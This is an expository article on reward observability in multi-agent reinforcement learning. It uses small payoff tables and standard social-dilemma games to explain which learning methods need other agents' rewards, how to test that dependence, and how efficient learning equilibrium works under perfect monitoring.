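# Reward observability in multi-agent learning: what agents can learn when they see each other's payoffs, and what fails when they cannot

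## What it means for one agent to see another agent's rewards

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more over time. This number is called a reward, or a payoff in games small enough to write out as a table. Agents that each learn only to increase their own reward often settle into behaviour that leaves all of them worse off than cooperation would. A common remedy is to make each agent's objective depend partly on how well the others are doing, which many methods measure by the others' rewards. Reward observability is whether, and how precisely, one agent sees the rewards another receives.

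An agent's *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent observes. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, which is one play of the game from start to finish. Researchers usually weight later rewards a little less, using a discount factor γ just below 1, so the return becomes r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) and so on. A *value function*, or *critic*, estimates the return still to come from the present situation. Many learners make an action more likely if things went better after it than the critic predicted.

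In a *Markov game*, several agents each pick an action at every step. The current state and the joint action (the list of all agents' actions) determine each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, write agent i's reward as a function of the state and all N actions. The other agents' actions therefore affect agent i's reward, but agent i receives that reward, and nothing in the definition of the game shows it to the others.

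The simplest objective that takes another agent into account is

u₁ = r₁ + w · r₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of agents 1 and 2, and w is a weight that the designer picks. With w = 0 agent 1 is selfish, and with w = 1 a point for agent 2 counts as much as a point for itself. Published methods use more elaborate social terms (inequity aversion, for instance, penalises differences between rewards), but the difficulty is already here. Agent 1 has to get r₂ from somewhere.

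### Two games that look alike to player 1

Two small games from *Efficient learning equilibrium* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2004) illustrate the difficulty. Game A is the paper's G2, and Game B is its G1. Player 1 picks Top or Bottom, player 2 picks Left or Right, and each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Game A, Left | Game A, Right | Game B, Left | Game B, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 9 | 0, 1 | 6, 0 | 0, 100 |
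| Bottom | 5, 11 | 1, 10 | 5, −100 | 1, 500 |

The two games differ only in player 2's payoffs, but that difference is enough to move the Nash equilibrium, the pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

In Game A, Left dominates Right for player 2 because it gives 9 rather than 1 if player 1 plays Top, and 11 rather than 10 if player 1 plays Bottom. A player 2 that maximises its own payoff therefore always plays Left. Player 1 then gets 6 from Top and 5 from Bottom, so it plays Top. The only equilibrium is Top/Left, with payoffs of 6 for player 1 and 9 for player 2. In Game B, Right dominates Left for player 2, giving 100 rather than 0 if player 1 plays Top, and 500 rather than −100 if player 1 plays Bottom. Player 1 then gets 0 from Top and 1 from Bottom, so it plays Bottom. The only equilibrium is Bottom/Right, with payoffs of 1 for player 1 and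 500 for player 2.

A selfish player 1 does not need to know which game it is in if it can predict player 2's move, because in both games Top is the best answer to Left and Bottom is the best answer to Right. Suppose instead that player 1 has the objective above with w = 1, and that player 2 plays Left. In Game A, Top is worth 6 + 9 = 15 and Bottom is worth 5 + 11 = 16, so player 1 should play Bottom. In Game B, Top is worth 6 and Bottom is worth 5 − 100 = −95, so it should play Top. More generally, Bottom is better in Game A for any w above one half, while Top is better in Game B for any positive w. An agent that cares about the other player therefore needs information that a selfish agent could do without.

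### Three levels of monitoring

How much of this player 1 can find out depends on what it sees after each round. Brafman and Tennenholtz distinguish three settings, in all of which the players start without knowing the payoff table. Under *perfect monitoring* each player sees both actions and both payoffs. Under *imperfect monitoring* it sees both actions but only its own payoff, and under *strict imperfect monitoring* only its own action and its own payoff. After one round of Top/Left, player 1's record looks like this:

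| Setting | Record in Game A | Record in Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect monitoring | Top, Left, own 6, other's 9 | Top, Left, own 6, other's 0 |
| Imperfect monitoring | Top, Left, own 6 | Top, Left, own 6 |
| Strict imperfect monitoring | Top, own 6 | Top, own 6 |

With perfect monitoring, player 1 can tell the games apart after a single round. In the other two settings, player 1 can't tell them apart from payoffs, however many rounds are played, because player 1's own payoffs are the same in each game. Player 1 can then learn only from player 2's choices, and player 2 may have reason to choose misleadingly.

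The first two settings are equivalent when both players always receive the same payoff. As Brafman and Tennenholtz point out, a player that knows its own payoff in such a game also knows the other's. Experiments that give the whole team one common reward therefore provide little evidence that a method works without access to others' rewards.

Economists who study repeated games often use "imperfect monitoring" to mean that a player sees the others' *actions* imperfectly. For example, a firm may observe the market price but not how much its rivals produced. A theorem about this kind of monitoring does not necessarily apply when agents can see all actions but not each other's payoffs.

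Game theorists also classify learning rules by the information they use, as distinct from the information the setting provides. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (Talebi, 2013) defines a rule as *uncoupled* if a player's behaviour depends only on its own payoff function and the history of everyone's actions. A rule is *payoff-based*, or completely uncoupled, if it depends only on the player's own past actions and the payoffs it received. A player using such a rule need not know how many other players there are. Payoff-based rules use exactly the information available under strict imperfect monitoring. Uncoupled rules come close to matching imperfect monitoring, but they assume the player knows its own payoff function from the start, whereas Brafman and Tennenholtz's players must discover theirs. An uncoupled rule can run in a simulator that displays every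 reward without using the other players' rewards, so the presence of those rewards in an experiment does not show that the method depends on them.

### Random, misread and hidden rewards

Monitoring levels specify who sees a reward, but not whether the reward is fixed or whether the observer reads it correctly. Suppose the players have just played Top/Left in Game A, where player 2's entry is 9.

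If rewards are *deterministic*, player 2 receives 9 every time this happens, and player 1 needs to see it only once to learn that entry. If rewards are *stochastic*, player 2 might receive 18 or 0 with equal probability, and player 1 may still need many rounds to learn that the mean is 9, even if it sees every payment without error. If the *observation is noisy*, player 2 receives 9 each time, but player 1 might read 7 one time and 12 the next. If the reward is *hidden*, player 1 doesn't observe the payment.

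Stochastic rewards and noisy observations are easy to confuse because they leave similar scatter in player 1's records, but they call for different responses. An agent that cares about realised outcomes has reason to react when player 2 really draws a 0, because player 2 is worse off that round, but not when player 1 has misread the reward as 0. The players agree on what happened after a random draw that both can see, whereas a misreading leaves them disagreeing, perhaps without either knowing it. Both problems can occur at once, when player 1 observes a random reward through a noisy channel.

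An agent can have a full view of the world and still not see other agents' rewards. In the main experiments of *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent sees the whole map and every move the others make, but never another agent's reward. It can watch its neighbour eat an apple, but it isn't shown the reward the neighbour received for eating it.

Seeing a reward is also different from knowing the reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to every state and joint action. The 9 after Top/Left is a realised reward, and it fills in one of player 2's four entries. With deterministic payoffs and perfect monitoring, three more well-chosen rounds complete the table. Conversely, a player that has Game A's table and sees both actions can work out the 9 without observing it. Talebi notes that knowing the others' payoff structure but not seeing what they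 earned is a milder restriction than uncoupledness, under which a player knows nothing of that structure. The difference between seeing rewards and knowing the function is much greater in a large Markov game, because the function covers a vast number of states and joint actions, most of which will never come up in training. Even an agent that sees every realised reward has only a sample of the function, limited to the states and joint actions that the current policies reach.

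### The test games

Most experiments on this subject use a few standard *sequential social dilemmas*, which are Markov games where the individually best policies leave everyone worse off than cooperation would. Hughes and colleagues give three conditions for such a game. First, an agent must get more reward when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects. Second, it must get more when everyone cooperates than when it cooperates and the others exploit it. Third, it must get more by defecting than by cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases.

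Researchers can't check these conditions from the rules alone when a game is played on a large map, so they create cooperating and defecting agents and measure what each kind earns. Hughes and colleagues made free-riders for one game by removing some agents' ability to do the useful work. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) has language models play a variant of the same game and uses a line in each agent's prompt to set its goal, which is either the good of the whole group or only its own score.

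Escape Room is the smallest of the games. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced it with N agents, a lever and a door that opens only when M agents pull the lever. An agent that leaves through the open door earns 10 and ends the episode. An agent loses 1 for pulling the lever or, while too few agents are pulling, for changing position. The best total is 9 with two agents and one puller, and 8 with three agents and two pullers. Mohamed and colleagues penalize only pulling the lever, give 10 to every agent at the open door, set M to half of N rounded up, and allow up to five steps. Their best total is 10(N − M) − M, or 17 for five agents. Selfish learners end at 0 in this version and below 0 in the original, so scores from the two are not directly comparable.

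In Clean Up, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. Waste builds up in a river away from the orchard and slows the growth of apples, which stops once the waste reaches a certain level. An agent can clean the river, but cleaning earns no reward, and the apples that grow as a result go to whichever agents are in the orchard. Hughes and colleagues start each episode with the waste just past the level at which growth stops, so no agent can eat until one has cleaned. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a library of fast versions of these games, keeps the river clean for the first 50 steps, after which waste arrives one tile at a time with probability 0.5. This probably makes learning easier at the start, because agents can discover that apples give reward before any of them has cleaned.

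In Commons Harvest, each apple an agent eats is worth a reward of 1. An eaten apple grows back only if others remain nearby, so agents cooperate by leaving some uneaten. In Guo and colleagues' version, the chance of regrowth per step is 0.025 with three or more apples within a radius of two cells, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one and zero with none. The average waits for the three nonzero chances are 40, 200 and 1,000 steps. An episode in Hughes and colleagues' version lasts 1,000 steps, and at that length a patch with one apple left is nearly lost. An empty patch never grows back.

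Many versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest add a beam that one agent can fire to penalize another. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) subtracts 1 from the reward of the agent that fires and 50 from the reward of the agent it hits. An apple is worth only 1, so a single hit can outweigh all the other rewards in an agent's record.

In the Coin Game, two agents, red and blue, move around a small grid (8 by 8 in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017)) and pick up red and blue coins. An agent gains 1 for any coin it takes, but if it steals a coin of the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Each theft therefore lowers the pair's total by 1, and two agents that ignore colour can expect to earn 0, as *JaxMARL* (2023) notes. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing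 Rewards* (2026) gives average payoffs per step of 0.5 each if both agents keep to their own colour, 0 each if neither does, and 1.5 against −0.5 if only one steals. The 1.5 looks too high, since it assumes the thief takes a coin of its own colour on every step, but a lower figure would not change the order of the payoffs, which is what makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) uses a penalty of 1 instead of 2, so a theft leaves the pair's total unchanged and the dilemma is noticeably milder.

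Two features of these games affect what an observer can learn. First, their randomness lies almost entirely in what happens next (where a coin appears, whether an apple grows back) rather than in the rewards. An apple, for example, always gives a reward of 1. There is a small exception when both agents reach a coin together. *JaxMARL* lets both collect it, while *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* randomises the order of the moves, so the payoff is fixed only on average. Good results in these games are therefore results for deterministic rewards, unless someone has added noise. Second, nearly every reward comes with a visible event, but the recipient does not always cause that event. In the Coin Game, an agent can lose 2 while standing at the far end of the grid, so an observer that tracks only that agent's actions will miss the loss.

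### Why rewards are visible in a simulator

A simulator has to compute every agent's reward to train any of them. In Guo and colleagues' library, one call takes all the agents' actions and returns the new observations and rewards, and one setting replaces individual rewards with a common reward. Showing agent 1 the reward of agent 2 takes about one line of code. Hughes and colleagues state that they let each agent observe a smoothed version of every player's reward at every step. Other experimenters may do the same without thinking of it as an assumption.

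Outside a simulator, an agent usually cannot read another agent's reward directly. Mohamed and colleagues argue that a reward is a private signal of how good an experience was for the agent that had it. They say that people do not see how rewarding something is for someone else, and that makers of rival autonomous vehicles have no reason to report their objectives to one another. But a company that trains its whole fleet of warehouse robots writes all of their reward functions and can share whatever it likes.

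It also matters whether an agent needs the rewards only during training or after deployment too. A social term is used during learning, so if the finished policy acts on ordinary observations alone, a designer can train it in a simulator where every reward is visible and then deploy it where none are. This does not work if the policy takes other agents' rewards as input, if the agents keep learning after deployment, or if they must learn alongside agents that somebody else built.

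## Finding out which rewards a learning rule depends on

You can check which rewards a learning method depends on by listing every quantity in its objective and update, then tracing each one to the data it comes from. The other agents' rewards may appear explicitly or be part of another quantity, such as a critic. Before looking for them, it helps to know when a method needs them.

### Why an agent's own data are not enough

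If player 2 always plays Left, a player 1 that gives player 2's payoff the same weight as its own does better with Bottom in Game A (by 1 point) and with Top in Game B (by 101 points). But player 1's own payoffs and the actions it sees are the same in both games, so any learning rule that uses only those must behave the same way in both and is wrong in at least one.

Randomising doesn't help. If player 1 plays Bottom with probability p, its average payoff falls short of the best choice by 1 − p in Game A and by 101p in Game B, and no value of p makes both shortfalls zero. The best compromise is p = 1/102, where player 1 gives up about 0.99 of the 1 point at stake in Game A to be fairly safe in Game B.

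The argument depends on player 2 playing Left in both games. If player 2 maximised its own payoff, it would play Right in Game B. Player 1 could then tell the games apart, but only by assuming that player 2 is neither exploring nor bluffing. Player 1 could instead assume that player 2's payoffs resemble its own, or ask player 2 and believe the answer. A method that acts on a social term without observing the other agent's rewards must rely on an assumption like these, and anyone judging the method should find out which one.

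### Where the rewards enter the social terms

In the formulas below, bold type marks the other agent's reward and anything computed from it. The formulas are for two agents.

The prosocial reward is a weighted sum:

u₁ = s · r₁ + (1 − s) · **r₂**

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) uses this form, following Peysakhovich and Lerer, with s between 0 (selfless) and 1 (selfish). Apart from scale, it is the objective r₁ + w · r₂ with w = (1 − s)/s. So when player 2 plays Left in Game A, player 1 switches to Bottom once s falls below two thirds.

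Inequity aversion compares the two agents' rewards. In a Markov game they may arrive on different steps, so Hughes and colleagues first give each agent a running trace of what it has earned:

e₁(t) = γλ · e₁(t − 1) + r₁(t)

**e₂(t)** = γλ · **e₂(t − 1)** + **r₂(t)**

u₁(t) = r₁(t) − α · max(**e₂(t)** − e₁(t), 0) − β · max(e₁(t) − **e₂(t)**, 0)

λ controls how fast old rewards fade. If γλ is 0.9, an apple counts as 1 when the agent eats it and as 0.35 ten steps later. An observer that misses one of player 2's apples therefore makes wrong comparisons for many steps. With more than two agents, the penalties are averages over all the others, so agent 1 needs a separate trace for each of them.

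Games A and B show that inequity aversion needs the other player's payoff too, but they show this only when player 2 plays Right. Against Left, an inequity-averse player 1 prefers Top in both games, whatever its α and β. Against Right with α = 0.1, Bottom is better in Game A (0.1 against −0.1) and Top is better in Game B (−10 against −48.9). With α = 5, which Hughes and colleagues combined with β = 0.05 to get their strongest results, Top is better against Right in both games. A pair of games can therefore reveal the dependence only if the social term being tested makes different actions better in the two games.

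Social value orientation describes an agent's attitude to others as an angle, where 0° means that it cares only about itself and 45° means that it gives both agents equal weight. Researchers use two different formulas under this name. Mohamed and colleagues add a weighted sum to the reward, with c as the strength of the term:

u₁ = r₁ + c · (cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · **e₂**)

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, instead calculate the angle between the two traces and penalise its distance from a target θ*, with strength k:

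θ = arctan(**e₂** / e₁)

u₁ = r₁ − k · |θ* − θ|

Both versions use the same rewards but can favour different actions. Against Left in Game A, the sum at 45° favours Bottom, because 5 + 11 exceeds 6 + 9. The penalty with a 45° target favours Top, because Top's payoffs of 6 and 9 make an angle of 56°, which is closer to 45° than the 66° made by Bottom's payoffs of 5 and 11. Demir and colleagues point out that the angle is ambiguous when rewards can be negative, because an agent that earns 1 while the other loses 1 has the same angle as an agent that loses 1 while the other earns 1.

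Wei and colleagues' own proposal, Altruistic and Fairness Preference (AFP), applies a social term to whole returns R instead of single rewards. When both returns are positive, it is

u₁ = (s · R₁^ρ + (1 − s) · **R₂**^ρ)^(1/ρ)

and a matching term subtracts the losses when returns are negative. At ρ = 1 this is the prosocial sum, and lower values of ρ put more weight on whichever agent has less. With the settings that they use in Clean Up (s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2), player 1 facing Left would prefer Bottom in Game A (8.8 against 8.0) and Top in Game B (0.01 against −16.8). Wei and colleagues describe AFP as a preference over expected future rewards, but their update uses the returns that the agents went on to collect. To compute the term for one step, agent 1 therefore needs player 2's rewards from that step to the end of the episode.

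### Selfish methods that use other agents' rewards

An agent with no social term may still use another agent's rewards to predict or influence what that agent will do. Nash Q-learning, which Hu and Wellman developed in the late 1990s, is an early example. Each agent keeps a table of estimated returns for every player and updates player 2's table with player 2's observed rewards. At each state, it treats the tables as a matrix game, finds a Nash equilibrium of that game and plays its own part of it. After Top/Left, the agent would enter 9 for player 2 in Game A and 0 in Game B. If it couldn't observe those rewards, it couldn't fill in player 2's table or compute the equilibrium.

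Opponent-shaping methods try to change what the other agent learns. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), agent 1 imagines that agent 2 is about to take one learning step, and picks its own parameters to do well after that step. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two policies, V₁ and V₂ are the agents' expected returns and η is agent 2's learning rate, then LOLA maximises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · (gradient of **V₂** with respect to θ₂)

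LOLA depends on agent 2's rewards through V₂, because the imagined step goes in the direction that raises agent 2's return. It also needs θ₂. A variant with opponent modelling estimates θ₂ from agent 2's observed actions, and *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* reports that it did significantly worse than LOLA with full access. This variant estimates only θ₂. The imagined step is still a gradient of V₂, so agent 1 needs agent 2's rewards or the function that produces them.

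When researchers test such methods on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they often write the expected return as an exact formula and differentiate it. Both players' payoffs are constants in that formula, so someone who looks only for observed rewards will miss them.

Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness (LOQA) does not use the imagined learning step. It assumes that agent 2 picks each action b with probability proportional to exp(Q₂(b)), where Q₂(b) is the return that agent 2 can expect after b. That return depends partly on how agent 1 behaves, so agent 1 can make agent 2 more likely to pick b by acting in ways that raise agent 2's return after b. Agent 1 needs agent 2's rewards to estimate Q₂.

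Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce this idea to a change in one number. Ordinary policy-gradient learning weights each action by its advantage A₁, which measures how much better things went than agent 1's critic predicted. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁ with

A₁(t) + c · (discounted sum of agent 1's past advantages) · **A₂(t)**

where c is a positive weight. Suppose c is 1 and an action costs agent 1 half a point (A₁ = −0.5) but benefits agent 2 (A₂ = 1). If agent 1's past advantages add up to 2, the total is 1.5 and agent 1 becomes more likely to repeat the favour. If they add up to −2, the total is −2.5 and it becomes less likely to. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Duque and colleagues obtained agents that played much like tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move.

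The training procedure uses r₂ even though the formula doesn't contain it, because Duque and colleagues obtain A₂ by training a second critic on the opponent's rewards. If A₂ were missing and the program used zero instead, the extra term would vanish and leave an ordinary selfish learner.

Duque and colleagues made both agents' values public in their version of the Negotiation Game, where two agents divide items that each may value differently. In the original game, an agent knows only its own values. They explained that Advantage Alignment would otherwise have had an unfair edge over the baseline agents, because it uses the opponent's value function. In their version, each agent names a number from 0 to 5 for an item. If the agents name p₁ and p₂, agent 1 receives p₁ · v₁ / max(5, p₁ + p₂), where v₁ is the item's value to agent 1. Suppose agent 1 values an item at 5 and agent 2 values it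 at 1. If both name 5, they receive 2.5 and 0.5. If agent 2 names 0 instead, agent 1 receives the full 5, so the total rises from 3 to 5. To recognise this as a favour, agent 1 has to know that the item was worth little to agent 2.

Publishing the values made the comparison with the baselines fair, but it also means the experiment does not test negotiation with private values. The policy takes the opponent's values as input, so the trained agents need them during play as well as in training.

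The method needs more rewards when there are more players. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, apply it to a simulation with five companies and three investors, where each player's update includes the advantages of the other seven. They also argue that the method, though built for selfish agents, has a cooperative bias early in training. A critic tends to lag behind an improving policy, so the sum of past advantages is positive on average, and the extra term then favours whatever is good for the others. When that average has one particular value, this part of the update is the same as learning from everyone's summed rewards.

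Reciprocators, the agents in *Reciprocal Reward Influence*, receive an extra reward for returning favours and injuries. The paper states that every agent sees the full state, all actions and all rewards. A Reciprocator measures its influence on agent 2 by comparing agent 2's expected return after the action it took with the average over the actions it might have taken:

**influence of 1 on 2** = **Q₂**(action taken) − average of **Q₂** over agent 1's policy

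balance(t) = balance(t − 1) + influence of 2 on 1 − **influence of 1 on 2**

extra reward(t) = balance(t − 1) · **influence of 1 on 2**

Agent 1 can use its own rewards to work out how agent 2 has affected it, but not how it has affected agent 2. If agent 2 plays Left and agent 1 usually picks each row half the time, playing Bottom has an influence of +1 on agent 2 in Game A and −50 in Game B. Agent 1 would therefore be returning a favour by playing Bottom in Game A, but retaliating by playing it in Game B. Reciprocators have an advantage over LOLA in that they don't need to know the other agent's learning algorithm, but they do need to know its rewards.

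A learning rule can still depend on other agents' rewards when each agent sees only some of the others. Demir and colleagues propose local versions of inequity aversion and social value orientation, in which an agent compares itself with others without constant access to everyone's data. When another agent is in view, the observer copies that agent's current reward trace, scaled to a common range. For an agent out of view, the observer takes the most recent estimate held by an agent it can see. These methods need no central record, but every estimate still starts from an agent's true rewards.

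Sharing parameters can also make one agent's learning depend on another's rewards. Duque and colleagues train Advantage Alignment by self-play, where copies of one network play each other. An update calculated from one copy's rewards changes the policy of every copy, even if the learning formula doesn't include other agents' rewards. Mohamed and colleagues prevent this in their experiments by giving each agent its own policy, critic and reward model.

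The table lists what each method needs. "Training" means that the finished policy can act without the others' rewards.

| Rule | What it reads | When |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial reward | Each other agent's reward at every step | Training |
| Social value orientation | The others' average reward trace | Training |
| Inequity aversion | Each other agent's reward trace | Training; also execution if the traces are policy inputs |
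| AFP | Each other agent's return to the end of the episode | Training |
| Local versions of inequity aversion and social value orientation | Traces of visible agents, and relayed estimates for the rest | Training |
| Nash Q-learning | All actions, and all rewards at every step | Training; execution uses the finished tables |
| LOLA | The opponent's return, policy parameters and learning rule | Training |
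| LOLA with opponent modelling | The opponent's return and actions | Training |
| LOQA | The opponent's rewards, through Q₂ | Training |
| Advantage Alignment | Every other agent's rewards, through extra critics | Training; also the opponent's values at execution in the Negotiation Game |
| Reciprocators | All actions and rewards | Training, which takes place while they face the other learner |

The entry for inequity aversion is conditional because Hughes and colleagues define the policy on a 15-by-15 window of the map but don't make clear whether the traces that agents observe also feed into the policy or only into the social term. The entry for Reciprocators matters for deployment as well as training, because they are meant to influence another agent while it is still learning and so need access to its rewards.

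### Testing a method

The first test is to block access to the other agents' rewards so that the program stops if it tries to use them, both during training and when running a finished policy. A stop during training shows which line of code needs the rewards, and a stop with the finished policy means the agent can't run where rewards are hidden. Replacing the rewards with zeros works less well because zero is a possible reward. For example, an inequity-averse agent that reads zero for everyone else will treat all of its own positive earnings as an unfair lead.

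Blocking access to player 2's payoffs won't detect payoffs written into a formula. To detect those, player 1 can be trained once in Game A and once in Game B, with the same random seeds and with player 2 following a fixed script. If player 1 learns to play differently, it must be using player 2's payoffs, since nothing else has changed. If it plays the same way, that is evidence that it doesn't use them only if a player with the true payoffs would have played differently. An inequity-averse player, for example, would play the same way in both games if player 2's script were to play Left.

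The next test is to add random errors to the rewards that agent 1 sees, while leaving the rewards that agent 2 receives unchanged. If cooperation collapses at small errors, the method needs exact values and may fail with any realistic estimate. Delaying the signal is also useful, because Hughes and colleagues found that inequity aversion lost its benefit when they delivered the social term late. A method may therefore depend on when the others earned their rewards as well as how much they earned. Cooperation might even improve when agent 1 stops seeing some of the rewards. Wei and colleagues note that when agent 1's actions barely affect another agent's rewards, those rewards only add noise and slow learning.

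The third test is to multiply one agent's rewards by a positive constant. This doesn't change which outcomes that agent prefers, so if another agent changes its behavior, its social term depends on the units of the first agent's rewards. The prosocial sum fails this test even in Game A. When player 2 plays Left, dividing player 2's payoffs by ten makes player 1 switch from Bottom to Top, because the sum is then 6.9 for Top and 6.1 for Bottom.

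Demir and colleagues ran this test in Commons Harvest with ten agents, five earning 0.5 per apple and five earning 1.5. Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents were so far behind that they stopped moving. Under social value orientation, they aimed their beams at the high-reward agents, which narrowed the gap. Both social terms treated a difference in units as a difference in behaviour. Both problems largely went away when Demir and colleagues measured each agent's trace against its own lowest and highest values so far and made comparisons local.

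A fourth test gives the agents different values. For example, one agent could earn points only for red apples and the other only for green, or the experimenter could restore the private values in the Negotiation Game. A method that infers other agents' rewards from an agent's own can pass the earlier tests if all agents value the same things. They do in the main experiments of Mohamed and colleagues, where agents score each other's experiences with a model of their own reward. If the method fails this fourth test, it was relying on the agents having the same values.

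How the experimenters chose their settings matters in all of these tests. Wei and colleagues picked s and ρ after a parameter search, and Mohamed and colleagues chose configurations partly by the group's total return. This is normal research practice, but calculating the total requires seeing everyone's rewards. A designer who can't see them in deployment must fix the settings beforehand or tune them on something else.

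Finally, the test should include two controls. The first gets the same rewards as the method under test but simply adds or averages them. In a two-agent version of Clean Up where the cleaning beam failed half the time, Wei and colleagues measured a total reward per step of 0.12 for selfish learners, 0.18 for learners given the average reward and 0.31 for AFP. The averaging learners already had both agents' rewards, so access to the rewards can't explain the gap between 0.18 and 0.31. In the investment simulation, Duque and colleagues likewise found that learners given summed rewards missed the best outcome once there were more than two companies and two investors, while Advantage Alignment still found it with up to ten agents in total.

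The second control replaces the social term with one that ignores the other agents but is otherwise as similar as possible. For inequity aversion, it replaces the penalty for being ahead with a penalty of β · e₁ on the agent's own recent earnings. In Clean Up, Hughes and colleagues found that groups of five agents with an aversion to being ahead settled into having two members regularly clean the river. They attribute this to the comparison with other agents, but a penalty on recent earnings might also reduce what agents gain from apples, and so what they give up by cleaning. If agents with the control term clean just as much, they don't need to see the others' rewards to cooperate in that game.

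## What agents can achieve when every reward is visible and fixed

When every agent sees every reward and the rewards never vary, playing each joint action once reveals the whole payoff table of a small game. The agents still have to decide how to play, and one of them may gain by abandoning the learning rule the others expect it to follow.

In fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules for games, a player picks the best reply to the mix of actions the other player has used so far. If both players use it in Game A, they settle at Top/Left, where player 1 earns 6 and player 2 earns 9. If player 2 instead plays Right slightly more than half the time and Left the rest, player 1's best reply is Bottom, which raises player 2's average to about 10.5 and lowers player 1's to about 3.

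Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games*, measure this temptation with a *rationality ratio*, which is the most an agent can earn in the long run by deviating from a rule, divided by what it earns by following it. In Game A the ratio for fictitious play is at least 10.5/9, or about 1.17. They prove that the ratio has no upper limit across all games, both for fictitious play and for regret matching, a rule that favours actions in proportion to how much better they would have done in the past. Making all payoffs visible does not protect players that use these rules, because neither rule uses the other player's payoffs.

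### Efficient learning equilibrium

Brafman and Tennenholtz treat the choice of a learning rule as a move in a game between the agents' designers. Most earlier work looked for rules that converge to an equilibrium if every agent uses them. Brafman and Tennenholtz argue that this makes sense for models of people, who are all built alike, but not for agents from different designers, who have no reason to pick the same rule. They therefore require the learning rules to be in equilibrium, so that no designer gains by changing their agent's rule while the other agent's rule stays the same. This must hold for every possible payoff table, and the agents start with no probability distribution over those tables.

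An *efficient learning equilibrium* must also work quickly. Let k be the number of actions each agent has, ε a small tolerance and δ a small probability of failure. The following must hold for some number of rounds T that is polynomial in k, 1/ε and 1/δ. If both agents follow their rules for at least T rounds, each one's average payoff is at least what it would get in some Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, minus ε. If one agent deviates, then from T rounds after the deviation its average payoff is at most ε higher than if it had complied, except with probability δ.

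Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that such an equilibrium exists for every two-player repeated game with perfect monitoring, and their proof supplies the algorithm. First the players explore. Player 1 plays its first action k times, then its second action k times, and so on, while player 2 cycles through its own actions. After k² rounds they have played every joint action once. In Game A this takes four rounds:

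| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top | Left | 6, 9 |
| 2 | Top | Right | 0, 1 |
| 3 | Bottom | Left | 5, 11 |
| 4 | Bottom | Right | 1, 10 |

Both players now have the full table, so each computes a Nash equilibrium and plays its part in it from then on. In Game A, they play Top/Left. If a game has several equilibria, the players need a shared rule for choosing one. Brafman and Tennenholtz's 2002 version uses the first equilibrium in an agreed ordering of the actions. Because of exploration, player 1 earns 12 fewer points in total than it would have by playing Top/Left from the start, so its average payoff is within 0.1 of the equilibrium payoff after 120 rounds.

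If a player departs from the schedule, or later from the equilibrium, the other stops pursuing its own payoff and tries to make the deviator's as low as possible. In a two-player game, it can hold the deviator to its *maximin value*, the most the deviator can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. Economists have long used such threats in the folk theorems, which show that players can sustain many outcomes of a repeated game by punishing anyone who deviates. Those theorems usually assume that players know the payoff table, but here a player may deviate during exploration, before the punisher has seen the whole table.

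Brafman and Tennenholtz solve this by having the punisher start with optimistic guesses. They scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and some maximum, and the punisher assumes that every joint action it hasn't yet seen gives the deviator 0. It plays the mix of actions that would hold the deviator to the lowest payoff if those guesses were right. Whenever a new joint action comes up, the punisher replaces its guess with the observed payoff and recomputes the mix.

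Suppose player 2 deviates in Game A, and player 1 begins punishing with every entry set to 0. All of player 1's actions look equally good, so suppose it plays Top. Player 2 answers with Left and gets 9, which player 1 records. Bottom now looks like the harsher punishment, so player 1 switches to it, and player 2 gets 11 by playing Left again. Player 1 records the 11, returns to Top and stays there. From then on player 2 can get at most 9, its maximin value. The 2 points it gained in a single round shrink towards nothing in the average.

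The method works because the deviator can't profit while keeping the punisher ignorant. If play stays on joint actions that the punisher has already seen, the punisher's calculation is correct for every action played, and the deviator gets no more than its maximin value on average. If play reaches a new joint action, the punisher learns an entry, which can happen at most k² times. One observation per entry is enough only because the payoffs are fixed.

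The time bound is polynomial but can still be enormous. For Game A, with payoffs up to 11 and a tolerance of 0.1, the constants in the 2004 proof give a bound of more than 100 trillion rounds. The bound has to cover every game of that size and every way of deviating, so it is a poor guide to how long punishment takes in a particular game.

Player 2 gets its maximin value of 9 at Top/Left, so player 1 can stop it from earning more than its equilibrium payoff but can't push it below that. This is why the definition requires only that deviating not benefit a player, without requiring that it leave the player worse off. Perfect monitoring also prevents player 2 from profiting by behaving as if the game were Game B, because player 1 can see that player 2 gets 9 at Top/Left. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that when players can't see each other's payoffs, no pair of rules can give the same guarantee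 for all games.

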